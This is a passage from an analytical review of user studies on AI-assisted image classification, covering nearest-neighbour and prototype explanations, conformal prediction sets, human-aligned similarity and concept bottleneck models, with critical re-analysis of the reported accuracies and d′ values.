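Overall accuracy doesn't show whether people became better at judging dog labels or just more suspicious of them. If half the dog labels were wrong and people with predicted-class examples were as lenient as the corresponding bird group, their score of 63.55% would imply a d′ of about 1.2. With that d′ and a better threshold, they could have reached 72%, which is more than the probable-class group scored. A change in threshold could therefore explain all of the gain on dogs, but not quite all of the gain on birds.

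The break-even accuracy for dogs also depends on the separate acceptance rates for right and wrong labels. We have no good reason to assume it is 71%, since both groups did better on dogs than on birds. But the re-ranked ResNet-50 is right on 86.31% of dog photographs, so any sizeable increase in false rejections would cause many errors there too.

The 63.55% is also surprisingly high, because people with three predicted-class examples in the 2021 dog experiment would have scored only about 56% on an even mix. The two experiments used different classifiers, photographs, participants and numbers of examples, any of which might explain the difference.

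### Weak points in the bird experiment

The participants were lay volunteers from the researchers' own institution. Nguyen and colleagues asked them to do their best but, unlike in the 2021 and 2022 experiments, applied no formal quality control. Careless answers are unlikely to have produced the gain, because they would normally bring both groups' accuracy closer to chance and hide a real difference. But they could partly explain the low scores.

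Nguyen and colleagues describe recruiting one set of people for each display and don't mention random assignment. They also analysed only people who finished all 30 trials. If more people gave up on one display because it was more tedious, the two remaining groups could have differed in patience. The paper doesn't report how many people gave up.

The main text lists 33 participants who saw predicted-class examples and 27 who saw probable-class examples, while the appendix lists 35 and 25. Both pairs total 60, but the trial counts of 990 and 810 match the main text, so the appendix figures are probably a mistake. The appendix also gives overall acceptance rates of 85.15% and 64.81%, whereas the separate results for right and wrong labels work out to about 83.9% and 65.3%. These discrepancies are too small to change the conclusions.

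It is unclear whether participants saw the confidence scores. According to the appendix, the researchers hid them to avoid bias, but the sample screens include them. In one predicted-class trial, Sam guesses "Painted Bunting" with 10% confidence, and in one probable-class trial he guesses "Brewer Blackbird" with 17%. Other samples have scores of 90% to 100%. If participants saw these numbers, they could have rejected the low-confidence labels without looking at the pictures. Both groups could have done this, so it wouldn't necessarily create a difference between them. But people's d′ would then partly measure how informative the scores were, and the pictures could have helped even less than they seem to have.

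The example trial in the slides suggests that people may have judged labels from the ResNet-50 alone, not from C × S. It shows a photograph of a tern with the ResNet-50's label, "Caspian Tern", and its 64% confidence. Re-ranking corrects that label to "Elegant Tern", so the photograph shouldn't have appeared as an error if the labels came from C × S. The picture may be just an illustration. If the labels did come from the ResNet-50 alone, the relevant accuracy would be 85.83%, and predicted-class examples would still score higher than probable-class examples, with projected scores of 81.3% and 75.5%.

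The experiment's most serious weakness is that it had no label-only group. In the 2022 bird experiment, people who saw no nearest neighbours scored 65.50%, about the same as the 64.58% scored here with probable-class examples. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, partly because the labels that C × S gets wrong may be harder to reject, since the comparator has already failed to find a better match. Still, probable-class examples may only undo the harm that predicted-class examples cause.

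### Rejecting the label without naming the bird

Participants didn't have to name the bird's species, although the probable-class display often included the right one. When the ResNet-50 mislabels a bird, the right species is among its other four probable classes about 82% of the time. This share may differ somewhat for C × S, because re-ranking changes both the errors and the five species shown. It can't be higher than about 88%, which is how often the right species is among the ten candidates for C × S when C × S makes an error.

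If people named the bird after rejecting a label, they would make up for only a small part of the loss from false rejections. Of the 1,000 photographs in the earlier calculation, people with probable-class examples would accept the right label for 707 and reject the wrong label for 56. If the right species were on the screen for 82% of those 56, and people always picked it, they would name about 46 more birds correctly, or 753 in total. If they accepted every label, they would name 886 correctly. The loss comes from the 179 right labels they would reject, because any other species they picked for those birds would be wrong. But people who choose among five named species don't have to start by rejecting the AI's answer, and they may doubt it less often when they have to commit to an alternative.

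## Experiments in which people choose or name the class

In the *PCNN* experiment, people could be marked correct for rejecting the label "Caspian Tern" even if their reason was poor. A choice task prevents this, because someone who doubts the label also has to find a better one. But it needs a list of candidates, which can itself help people by ruling out wrong answers. A gain in accuracy may therefore come from the shorter list, the pictures beside it, or practice during the experiment.

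### Four candidates with explanations

Kim and colleagues ran 19 studies of 50 people each on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. For the bird photographs in CUB-200, they tested four kinds of explanation. GradCAM and BagNet produce heatmaps, while ProtoPNet and ProtoTree compare the input with patches of training photographs, which makes them much closer to nearest-neighbour examples.

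Hoffmann and colleagues also tested ProtoPNet, which has ten patches for each species and predicts the species with the highest weighted total of similarity scores. ProtoTree arranges its patches in a decision tree. At each step it checks whether the input contains a certain patch and follows one of two branches, until it reaches a species.

After pilot studies, the researchers simplified both explanations. ProtoPNet's users saw the matching patches but not the similarity scores. On the choice task, ProtoTree's users saw the network's earlier decisions, then made the last two themselves to reach one of four species.

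Each bird study hid the species names and used either the agreement task, with a single prediction, or the distinction task, with four candidates. The right species was always among the four, so random guessing would score 25%.

| Explanation | Right predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | d′ | Right species chosen when the network was right | Right species chosen when the network was wrong |
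|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 0.15 | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 0.50 | 45.6% | 32.0% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 0.53 | 54.5% | – |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 0.09 | 33.8% | – |

The d′ values are calculated from the two columns before them. ProtoPNet's d′ is close to the 0.58 for predicted-class examples in *PCNN*, although people in the *PCNN* experiment also knew the species name.

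On average, people believed about 60% of the wrong predictions. Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias and conclude that explanations make people trust predictions whether or not they are right. The figures don't quite establish that, because the studies had no group without explanations. People who see neither a name nor an explanation have nothing to judge. Participants may simply lean towards "yes" when a computer offers an answer. The agreement task does show that the explanations did little to help people tell right predictions from wrong ones.

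ProtoPNet's distinction task is the closest here to a choice task with probable-class examples, since each candidate came with its own matching patches. People chose the right species 54.5% of the time. The names were hidden, so people using the list alone would have been right 25% of the time, and the pictures must account for the rest.

That figure covers only photographs that ProtoPNet had classified correctly, where the right species is also the one whose patches match best by the network's own measure. The GradCAM results suggest that this restriction matters a lot. People shown GradCAM explanations chose the right species 71.2% of the time when the network was right, but only 26.4% when it was wrong, about the same as guessing.

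Users shown GradCAM heatmaps also had to guess which species the network had predicted. When the network was wrong, they identified its prediction 53.6% of the time, about twice as often as they identified the right species. The heatmaps seem to have conveyed the network's prediction rather than the bird's species. On an even mix of right and wrong predictions, these users would name the right species 48.8% of the time, slightly less than the 50% they would get by always choosing the network's prediction.

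ProtoTree's users did only a little better than guessing. A likely reason is that ProtoTree's similarity scores had almost no correlation (0.06) with people's own ratings of similarity. Trouble with decision trees may have contributed but was probably not the main reason, since users answered 86.5% of questions about a simple example tree correctly.

Kim and colleagues found no significant relation for ProtoPNet either. This is weaker evidence of a mismatch, because the reported p-values match what a test on only ten data points would give, and such a test could easily miss a moderately strong relation.

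*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) argues that these tests are unfair to prototype methods because people can't reliably rate vague qualities on a fine scale, and because splitting the patches by class and hiding the similarity scores doesn't match how the networks classify images. The first objection applies more to the ratings than to the choice among four candidates. The second is partly reasonable if the aim is to test whether people can follow the network's reasoning. But people who saw ProtoPNet's scores could have picked the species with the highest ones without looking at the patches, so hiding the scores was a reasonable way to test the pictures.

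Despite these results, participants valued explanations. For low-risk uses such as identifying birds, they wanted a model without explanations to be 6.2% more accurate, on average, before they would prefer it.

### Likely classes against random ones

*ProDG* gave people an easier task, with two options instead of four. The method generates example pictures instead of retrieving photographs. It adjusts the text input to an image generator until the pictures strongly activate one internal feature of the classifier and little else. To explain a label, it shows pictures for the features that contributed most to that label.

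Participants filled in an online questionnaire with three photographs from ImageNet and three from CUB-200. For each photograph, they picked which of two explanations matched it better, one built from likely classes and the other from random classes. On ImageNet, they picked the likely-class explanation 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They did worse on the CUB-200 birds, which the paper attributes to how alike the species look.

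Both options contained the same kind of pictures and people relied only on those, so the gain over guessing came from the images. But a random class is usually easy to reject. If the input is an Elegant Tern, the random alternative will usually be something like a woodpecker or a sparrow, which someone could rule out without knowing how to tell an Elegant Tern from a Caspian Tern.

The ImageNet result also comes from just three photographs, and a different three could have given quite a different score. Its p-value implies only about 60 to 80 answers. The paper lists lower scores for two rival methods, 57% for EPIC and 59% for InfoDisent, but these probably come from studies with different numbers of answers, since the reported spreads and p-values can't all fit one sample. The lead of about 15 points is therefore unreliable.

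### Letting the length of the list vary

In these experiments, people saw the same number of candidates for every photograph. The *PCNN* display likewise shows five species even when the classifier is nearly certain, which may be one reason people rejected so many correct labels. Conformal prediction makes the list longer when the classifier is less sure. It works with any classifier that scores its classes and requires no retraining.

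The simplest version has one parameter, $\alpha$, the share of photographs for which the list may leave out the right class:

1. Collect $n$ labelled photographs that the classifier didn't see in training. These are the calibration photographs.
2. For each one, compute $s=1-p$, where $p$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the right class. A high $s$ means that the classifier did badly.
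3. Sort the values of $s$ from smallest to largest, and let $q$ be the one in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$.
4. For a new photograph, list every class whose $1-p$ is at most $q$.

The resulting list $C(x)$ is called a prediction set, and it satisfies

$$P\bigl(y\in C(x)\bigr)\ge 1-\alpha,$$

where $y$ is the right class. The reason is fairly simple. If the new photograph comes from the same source as the calibration photographs, the value of $s$ for its right class is equally likely to land in any position among theirs. It is therefore no larger than $q$ with probability at least $1-\alpha$, and whenever that happens, the right class is on the list.

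Suppose there are 999 calibration photographs and $\alpha$ is 0.05. The threshold is then the 950th value of $s$. If that value is 0.75, the list includes every class with a probability of at least 25%. For the tern that the classifier scored at 64% Caspian and 31% Elegant, the list would contain only those two species. If the classifier scored a bird at 95% for one species, the list would contain only that species.

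The guarantee is an average over all photographs. A 95% guarantee could mean 99% for hummingbirds and 75% for terns, so for a user who photographs mainly terns, the right species would be left out far more than 5% of the time. The guarantee can also fail if users' photographs are blurrier than the calibration photographs.

This rule sometimes gives an empty list, for example when no class reaches 25%. Two of the trials below used a more elaborate rule called RAPS. It goes down the classifier's ranking, adding up the probabilities, and keeps classes until the total exceeds a threshold. Beyond a certain rank, each class also adds a fixed penalty to the total, which keeps the lists short.

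*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that the best way to use a prediction set is "underdefined". With calibrated probabilities, a person would know how much to favour the Caspian over the Elegant Tern, but a prediction set's guarantee covers only the set as a whole. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether people use these sets well.

### Do people do better with these lists?

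Three trials tested prediction sets on image labelling, and none of them focused on fine-grained classes.

| Trial | Classes | Example images | Choice outside the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez | 16 broad categories | No | Forbidden in one version, allowed in the other |
| Cresswell and colleagues | 20 everyday objects | Not beside the candidates | Allowed |
| Zhang and colleagues | 1,000 ImageNet classes | One per class, on request | Allowed |

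*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) used photographs of household objects taken from awkward angles. Each photograph appeared for only 0.22 seconds, to make the task harder. One group of 50 people saw only the 20 class names. A second group also saw the classifier's three most probable classes, and a third saw a prediction set. Everyone practised on 20 photographs first and learned the right answer after every trial.

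The researchers matched the two kinds of list to include the right class about equally often. In the test, the right class was in the top three for 95.0% of photographs and in the prediction set for 94.1%. But the prediction sets were much shorter, averaging 1.68 classes.

People given prediction sets were significantly more accurate than people given three classes (p = 0.01) and people given no help. People given three classes were not significantly more accurate than people given no help (p = 0.1). All groups had the same practice and none saw example images beside the candidates, so the gain came from the varying length of the list.

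Most of the advantage of prediction sets appeared when the set had a single class. People then knew that the classifier had fairly high confidence, whereas people with the top three still had to consider two wrong classes. The researchers also hid which of the three the classifier ranked first, which probably made the top-three list less useful than it would be in an app that showed the classifier's scores.

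The trial also meets the test for complementary accuracy on these photographs. All three groups scored above the classifier's 83.3%, and people with prediction sets did better than people alone. The comparison is fairer than in the 2022 bird study, because Cresswell and colleagues didn't select photographs to include extra errors. But people had less than a quarter of a second to look at each photograph. With more time, they might well recognise nearly all the objects unaided and gain little from the classifier.

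Prediction sets were more useful when the classifier was more accurate. When the researchers switched to a less accurate classifier, which was right only 61.1% of the time, people's accuracy with prediction sets fell a good deal, while their accuracy with three classes changed less. For a few objects that the classifier often got wrong, such as bandages and batteries, people tended to do worse with its lists than without them.

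Cresswell and colleagues didn't include a group that saw only the most probable class, so their trial can't show whether a varying list is better than a plain label. Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) made that comparison in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*. They divided 600 people into four groups. One group had no AI, one saw a single label with its confidence score, one saw ten labels with scores, and one saw a prediction set without scores.

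Each person labelled 16 ImageNet photographs, choosing from all 1,000 classes. Twelve of the photographs had severe artificial damage such as blur, frost or snow, and eight of the 16 were hard for the classifier. Average accuracy was 41% without AI, 63% with one label, 64% with ten labels and 66% with a prediction set, so most of the gain came from having any AI suggestion.

Judging from its accuracy on the selected photographs, the classifier's first label was right about 57.5% of the time on this mix. All three groups with AI were right more often than that, and more often than the people who worked without AI. But the experimenters had chosen an unusually hard mix, and the same classifier is right on 82.5% of undamaged photographs.

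This is the only one of the three trials in which people could see a typical photograph of each candidate class, by moving the mouse over its name. Each photograph was chosen by hand as a clear example of its class and was the same for every input, so it wasn't a nearest neighbour. People without AI could see the same photographs while searching the full list of classes, so the differences between groups are due to the lists and don't show whether the photographs helped. About 14% of participants said the photographs helped.

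### The price of alternatives when the first label is right

Zhang and colleagues report separate results for photographs that were damaged but still easy for the classifier. The first label was right for all of those they selected. People scored 89.6% when they saw only that label, 85.7% when they saw ten labels, and 79.5% when they saw a prediction set. The wrong alternatives seem to have led people away from the right label, much as rival species led people in *PCNN* to reject correct labels.

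The sets also lacked confidence scores, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that these scores helped people who saw ten labels find the right one. This could explain why people did better with ten labels than with a set, but not why they did worse with either than with a single label.

The order reversed on undamaged hard photographs with fairly short sets (eight classes on average). People scored 74.2% with a set, 64.5% with ten labels and 55.6% with one label, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. The first label was right for only 40% of these photographs, so people had far more to gain from alternatives.

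The ResNet-50 bird classifier in *PCNN* gives a rough example of this balance. It ranks the right species first for about 86% of photographs and second for about 7%. If an app showed people both species every time, and they always chose the second when it was right, they would still have to choose the first in about 92% of the cases where it was right to match the classifier's own accuracy. People who sometimes missed the second species would have to choose the first even more often when it was right.

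A list of varying length improves this trade-off. If the app shows only one species when the classifier is confident, people have fewer chances to abandon a right answer. They choose between species mainly on images where the first label is often wrong. Evidence from household objects suggests that prediction sets also have the greatest advantage over a fixed list of three on such images.

People already know what household objects such as candles and bottle openers look like, so a shorter list of names is enough to help them. For birds, a list such as "Caspian Tern, Elegant Tern" is of little use to a lay person without pictures. With pictures, the result would depend on how well people can compare the pictures, which none of these three trials measured.

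### When the right class isn't on the list

In Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, 2,751 people labelled noisy photographs and made 194,407 choices. The photographs came from 207 detailed ImageNet classes, which the dataset merges into 16 broad ones such as dog, bird and truck. People had to recognise a bird but not identify the kind of bird, so even this trial did not test fine-grained classification.

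The trial compared two rules. Under the strict rule, people had to choose from the prediction set, so they were certain to be wrong if it left out the right class. Under the lenient rule, they could also select "Other" and then pick any class. If the set was empty, both rules let people choose any class. The lenient rule gave people more options, but the strict rule produced higher accuracy at every competitive value of $\alpha$.

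This makes sense if people can't tell when a list has left out the right class. Suppose the list includes the right class for 95 photographs out of 100, and a person chooses a class outside it for ten. At most five of those choices can be right, so at least five must be wrong. People in the lenient version, like people judging a bird label, had to recognise the uncommon cases where the classifier had failed.

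Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez also found that people were more accurate with shorter lists, as long as the list included the right class and the photograph wasn't too easy. Since people saw no example images, the benefit of a well-chosen list came entirely from narrowing the options. People working alone were right 76.0% of the time, and the classifier was right 84.8% of the time.

The strict rule can harm individual users even when it raises average accuracy, because someone who would have named the object correctly may not be offered the right answer. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) uses the same choices to estimate how often this happens and to study how to limit it without losing too much accuracy. With terns, few lay people would know the answer unaided, so the strict rule would probably do them little harm, but it would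 harm an expert more.

People in the household-object trial could choose a class that wasn't on the list. They were told that the list would include the right answer about 94% of the time, and they chose from it 95% of the time. With three classes, they chose from it 97% of the time. These rates don't show that people went outside the list when it lacked the right answer, because someone who did so at random for one photograph in twenty would also choose from the list 95% of the time.

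The harm from a bad list is clearest in the damaged photographs that the classifier found hard:

| Photographs and measure | No AI | One label | Ten labels | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets of about 30 classes: accuracy | 23.6% | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Sets of about 30 classes: right class shown | – | 0% | 60% | 90% |
| Sets of about 91 classes: accuracy | 52.2% | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |
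| Sets of about 91 classes: right class shown | – | 10% | 20% | 90% |

For the photographs in the last two rows, the ten-label list included the right class only 20% of the time. People with this list scored 22 points lower than people with no AI, although they could choose any of the 1,000 classes. Many must have settled for a wrong class on the list when they could have found the right one without it.

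A list of ten labels without the right class hurt people's performance more than a single wrong label did. One explanation is that people look elsewhere when a single label is obviously wrong, but usually find something plausible among ten. In support of this, 60% of the people with one label described searching the class hierarchy for a better match, compared with 23% and 28% in the other two AI groups. Each pair of rows covers only ten photographs, so the exact sizes of the differences in performance could change with different photographs.

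The prediction sets avoided most of this harm, but only by growing very long. With about 91 classes listed, people did no better than those with no AI. A bird app couldn't usefully display 91 nearest neighbours, and if it cut the list to five, it would leave out the right species more often. If people then treat those five as the only options, as many did here with lists of ten, they will name the wrong bird with some confidence whenever the right one is missing.

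When people misclassified undamaged photographs, the right class had been on their list about 80% of the time if they were given ten labels, and about 60% of the time if they were given prediction sets. Better pictures of the candidate classes could help people recognise the right class when it is listed.

### Teaching people to do without the list

People could also study the comparison pictures first and then name new birds without help. To show that the pictures helped, a study would need a second group that practised on the same photographs with the same feedback but without the comparison pictures, because practice alone could improve performance. The household-object trial gave everyone feedback, so participants may have learned something about the objects, but the people who had lists did not take a later test without them.

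Counterfactual images, which can be used for teaching, show how an input would look if it belonged to another class. Kim and colleagues count methods by Goyal and colleagues (2019) and by Wang and Vasconcelos (2020) as counterfactual explanations. *Teaching Humans Subtle Differences with DIFFusion* (2025) describes a system that makes counterfactual images with an image generator. The system works backwards from a photograph to the generator's starting point, shifts the numerical description of the class towards the other class, and generates the picture again. The categories included butterflies, retinal scans and black holes.

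*PRAIB* (2026), a benchmark of peer reviewing with language models, quotes a review of this work. According to the review, people learned to tell the categories apart significantly better from the pictures than from the baselines. This is weak evidence because the review doesn't give the size of the gain or describe the baselines, and a language model may have helped write it. The reviewer also warns that people might still find it hard to describe a difference that is very subtle or counterintuitive.

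In principle, an edited photograph has an advantage over a nearest neighbour as a teaching aid. Two photographs of different terns also differ in pose, lighting and background, so a learner has to work out which differences matter. If the generator changes only what separates the species, the learner can see the same bird with each species' bill. But if it changes something irrelevant, or gives the second bird the wrong bill, the learner will pick up a false rule. Spitzer and colleagues found, using text explanations of architectural styles, that people can carry such a rule into later decisions they make on their own.

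## Experiments that change which examples are chosen or how they are shown

Photographs of two terns always differ in more than the bill, but a designer can choose which photographs to show, mark the parts to compare, or name the features that matter. Few experiments test one of these choices on its own and measure accuracy, and only some of those use classes that look much alike. The largest change in accuracy came from retraining the similarity measure.

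### Neighbours that look similar to people

Hoffmann and colleagues found that a network can score two patches as highly similar even when a person sees nothing in common between them. In *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023) trained a network on people's judgements of similarity, then tested whether the neighbours it selected helped people more.

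Workers on Prolific saw a reference picture and two candidates, and chose the candidate that looked more like the reference. They made 4,000 such choices for photographs of butterflies and moths and 2,000 for chest X-rays. Liu and colleagues then trained a ResNet-18 to minimise

$$\lambda\sum\bigl[-\log p(y\mid x)\bigr]+(1-\lambda)\sum\max\bigl(d(r,a)-d(r,b)+1,\;0\bigr).$$

The first sum is the usual classification loss, which is small when the network gives the right class $y$ a high probability. In the second sum, $r$ is the reference, $a$ is the candidate the worker chose, $b$ is the other candidate, and $d$ is the distance between two pictures' features. A choice adds nothing to the loss once $b$ is at least one unit farther from $r$ than $a$ is. With $\lambda=0.5$, training fits one set of features to both the class labels and the workers' choices.

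The comparison network was a ResNet-18 trained only to classify. Both networks classified 97.5% of the test butterflies and moths correctly, so using the human judgements did not reduce accuracy on these images.

People then saw a test picture with one labelled example from each class, but no AI label, and chose the test picture's class. This is the probable-class display with two classes, so random guessing would score 50%. Each condition had 30 people for the butterfly and moth pictures and about 50 for the X-rays.

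| Examples shown | Butterflies and moths | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Random picture from each class | 77.5% | 65.9% |
| Nearest from each class, ordinary features | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| Nearest from each class, human-aligned features | 95.3% | 79.1% |
| Nearest from predicted class, farthest from the other, ordinary features | 79.5% | 77.0% |
| Nearest from predicted class, farthest from the other, human-aligned features | 97.8% | 90.0% |

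Neighbours from the ordinary network did significantly worse than random pictures on butterflies and moths, and about the same on X-rays. Human-aligned neighbours did much better than either on both tasks.

The last two rows are less useful as a guide to design. Anyone who picks the more similar picture will usually pick the classifier's predicted class, so the display reveals its prediction. This works here because the classifier is almost always right. When it is wrong, the same selection rule shows the best match from the wrong class and the worst match from the right one. Liu and colleagues used this rule to test their features and advise against using it in practice.

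The 35-point gap on butterflies and moths is hard to explain by similarity alone, because the two networks differed only slightly in how well they matched people's judgements of it. When 30 other people compared the two networks' neighbours from the input's own class, they preferred the human-aligned network's neighbours only 53% of the time. On new choices between two candidates, the human-aligned network matched people's choices 71% of the time and the ordinary one 63%. The test set had only 40 photographs, and everyone in a condition saw the same neighbours from a single trained network, so a few misleading neighbours could have lowered many people's scores. The gap is too large for that to explain all of it, but another training run might give quite a different figure. The two networks also differed in size, with 50 features per picture in the human-aligned one and 512 in the other.

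The study had no group without examples, so the closest substitute is the comparison with random pictures. Examples from the human-aligned search helped people more than a random butterfly and a random moth did. But the neighbours from the ordinary network may have left people worse off than no pictures at all.

### When human similarity would not help

People may judge similarity by features that have nothing to do with the class. Liu and colleagues explored this with drawings of two fictional insects. The class depended only on head and body size, not on tail length or texture. A simulated person judged similarity by a distance over the four features, with weights that could vary.

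When the simulated person looked only at tail and texture, it chose the right class 60.3% of the time using neighbours from a network trained on all of its judgements, compared with 75.3% using the ordinary network's neighbours. Dropping every judgement that favoured a candidate from the wrong class raised the first figure to 75.9%. When the person gave all four features equal weight, it scored 100% with the network trained on the filtered judgements and 92.9% with the ordinary one.

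The filter uses class labels, so the benefit could have come from extra information about the classes. To check, Liu and colleagues trained a version on artificial judgements in which pictures of the same class always counted as more similar. With a simulated person whose sense of similarity mostly matched the classes, this version scored 72.3%, well below the ordinary network's 89.7%. A version trained only on comparisons between two candidates of the same class, which contain no information about the labels, scored 96.0%. The gain therefore came from information about what the simulated person found similar.

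For the real butterflies and moths, the researchers filtered out about 16% of the workers' judgements. The share could easily be higher for terns, because lay people may match birds by pose or overall colour and ignore the bill. A search trained on such judgements would find birds that look alike to the user without making the right species easier to recognise. The distinction between butterflies and moths is also much broader than that between two species of tern. The butterfly and moth photographs came from only four species, two in each class, and some of these look very different from each other.

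### Highlighting matching regions

A search can return the same neighbours but also mark the parts that made them relevant. In the 2022 bird experiment, drawing boxes around matching patches raised accuracy on a balanced test but did not raise d′. In *Advancing Post-Hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting* (2023), Kenny, Delaney and Keane chose regions by their importance to the classifier whose label was being explained. They matched these only to regions that were also important in the training photograph.

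One of their two methods uses the same kind of feature grid as the earlier studies:

1. An importance map scores each position in the input's grid by how much it contributes to the label.
2. The method takes the most important position and its list of features, $\omega$.
3. It retrieves the input's 50 nearest training photographs.
4. Among all the positions in those photographs, it finds the one whose features are closest to $\omega$.

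The last step considers only positions that mattered to the network in the training photograph as well. If $C_{n,i,j}$ is the feature list at position $(i,j)$ of neighbour $n$, and $M_{n,i,j}$ is its importance, the method minimises

$$\lVert \omega-C_{n,i,j}\rVert \quad\text{subject to}\quad M_{n,i,j}>\frac{\max(M_n)}{\alpha}.$$

A larger $\alpha$ includes less important positions. Repeating the search for the next most important positions gives several pairs of matching regions. The second method divides photographs into irregular patches of similar pixels, so it can work with networks that have no such grid.

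Kenny and colleagues give an ImageNet example in which a network labels a zebra as a fence. The highlighted regions are blue background and grass, which the network had learned to associate with fences. With unmarked photographs of fences, a user would have to guess why the network made the mistake.

To test whether the regions mattered to the classifier, the researchers hid them in the training photographs and trained the network further. On CUB-200, accuracy was 45.86% when they hid every patch that supported the prediction and 61.55% when they hid random patches. The difference was much smaller on ImageNet, where accuracy was 65.68% and 68.41% respectively.

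The user study used ImageNet, where hiding these regions had made less difference. It compared neighbours with and without highlighting, and only the highlighted ones gave people a better calibrated sense of whether an ambiguous label was correct. That is encouraging, but it may not mean that people accept or reject more labels correctly, because someone could feel less sure about a wrong label and still accept it.

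### Pictures of single features

*CoProNN* (Chiaburu, Haußer and Bießmann, 2024) replaced the neighbours, which resemble a bee in many ways at once, with generated pictures that each illustrate one feature. An entomologist chose three features that distinguish five often-confused wild bee species, and the image generator Stable Diffusion produced the pictures from short descriptions of those features.

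| Species | Fuzzy orange | Fuzzy yellow with black stripes | Smooth, shiny dark brown |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Andrena fulva* | Yes | No | No |
| *Andrena bicolor* | Yes | No | Yes |
| *Andrena flavipes* | No | No | Yes |
| *Bombus pratorum* | Yes | Yes | No |
| *Bombus lucorum* | No | Yes | No |

Each species has its own combination, so someone who could judge all three features would be able to name any of the five.

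A ResNet-50 classifies the bee. The method then searches the generated pictures and some random ones for the ten whose features are nearest to the input's. If at least four of the ten illustrate "fuzzy orange", the explanation lists that feature as present. At most two features can pass this threshold, which is enough for these species because none has more than two. The generated bees look distorted, but Chiaburu and colleagues accept this because the pictures only have to illustrate a texture or colour.

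Their user study randomly assigned 80 people to see either the AI's label alone or the label with the feature explanation. Everyone classified ten bees, and the label was wrong for two. For those two, the researchers chose cases where the listed features also fitted the wrong species. This made the test demanding because the explanation supported the mistake, much as predicted-class examples do when the classifier is wrong.

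Chiaburu and colleagues conclude that the method is effective when people and a classifier work together, but the study was too small to determine its effect on over-reliance. After exclusions, 41 people remained in the label-only group and 34 in the other, and these groups gave 82 and 68 answers when the label was wrong. A difference in over-reliance of less than about 16 percentage points could therefore be chance. The researchers also excluded people who classified fewer than four bees correctly. Because the study measures this score, the exclusion could bias the comparison if one display produced more very low scores than the other, though it affected only five people.

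### Letting people choose the regions

A 2024 follow-up to CHM-Corr let people choose which regions of the bird the classifier compared with the training photographs, and see whether its label changed. Their accuracy was not reliably higher than with fixed boxes.

An earlier result suggests why. CHM-Corr became less accurate when Nguyen and colleagues made it compare the body parts that bird guides rely on. If comparing those parts doesn't improve the classifier, a user who selects the bill can't expect a better label. Many users also won't know which regions to select, because they lack the expertise to know, for example, that a tern's bill matters.

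Choosing a region also gives the classifier very little information. The person selects the area to compare, but the network still does the comparison with the same features as before. If the label then changes, the user can't tell whether the new one is better. Reporting that "the chest has stripes" would give the system a fact about the bird.

### Naming the features of two sparrows

In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) tested a concept bottleneck model, which first detects a set of named features and then computes the label from those features alone. Users can correct a feature, which may change the label.

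The researchers analysed data from 342 people who had to tell Le Conte's sparrows from Savannah sparrows. The model used six features, three typical of each species, such as a warm-coloured eyebrow for Le Conte's and a striped chest for Savannah. Each person classified ten photographs without feedback. The AI's label was right for eight of the ten, close to the model's 81.4% accuracy on its own test photographs. This is more realistic than the even split of right and wrong labels in *PCNN*.

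One group worked without AI, and another saw only the label. The other two groups saw the label and the detected features, and one of them could also edit those features.

| Display | Accuracy | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73% | 74% | about 69% | 1.1 |
| Label | 79% | 85% | about 55% | 1.2 |
| Label and features | 82% | 90% | about 50% | 1.3 |
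| Label and editable features | 83% | 89% | 60% | 1.5 |

Figures marked "about" are calculated from the other accuracies, and rounding could move them by four or five points. The d′ values are calculated from the two columns before them. For the group without AI, d′ reflects how often people happened to agree with labels they never saw.

Both groups with features were significantly more accurate than the group without AI (p = 0.016 for fixed features and 0.005 for editable ones), while the label-only group was not (p = 0.512). However, neither feature group was significantly more accurate than the label-only group, so their three-to-four-point advantage over it may be due to chance.

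Much of the improvement came from people following the AI more often. Compared with having no AI, seeing its label raised people's accuracy by 11 points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 14 points when it was wrong. The pattern was the same for people shown fixed features. With four right labels for every wrong one, the gains outweigh the losses. If only half the labels had been right, both groups would have scored about 70%, slightly less than people without AI.

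Editable features may have helped more. The group that had them resisted wrong labels somewhat better than the other AI groups and followed right ones about as often as the group with fixed features. Its d′ is about 0.3 higher than the label-only group's, or roughly two standard errors if all answers are independent. Its accuracy of 83% is also higher than the AI's 80% and the unaided group's 73%. That would be complementary accuracy, but Bogani and colleagues don't test the three-point lead over the AI, which could be due to chance.

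### Who edited the features

Of the 86 people who could edit features, 30 never did. Without them, the group's accuracy rises to 86%, significantly higher than the label-only group's (p = 0.049). The excluded 30 must have averaged about 77%, slightly below people who saw only the label.

This comparison has a self-selection problem, because people who click on features may be more careful and would probably have scored above average with any display. The label-only group also contained careless people, but the same rule could not be used to remove them.

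Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that self-selection is unlikely to explain the whole result. In a parallel study, people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent, and removing non-editors didn't bring a comparable improvement. Their regression tables weaken this argument. For sparrows, removing non-editors raised the odds ratio for a correct answer with editable features, relative to no AI, from 1.98 to 2.69. For emails the ratio also rose, but by less, from 1.65 to 2.04.

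People also classified sparrow photographs more accurately when they made at least one edit (88%) than when they made none (79%). They changed 33% of wrongly detected features and only 5% of correct ones, so they were mostly fixing real mistakes. But people may be more likely to edit when they can see the features clearly, and those photographs would be easier to classify anyway. Assigning some people to check every feature before answering would avoid both problems.

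### What the sparrow groups knew beforehand

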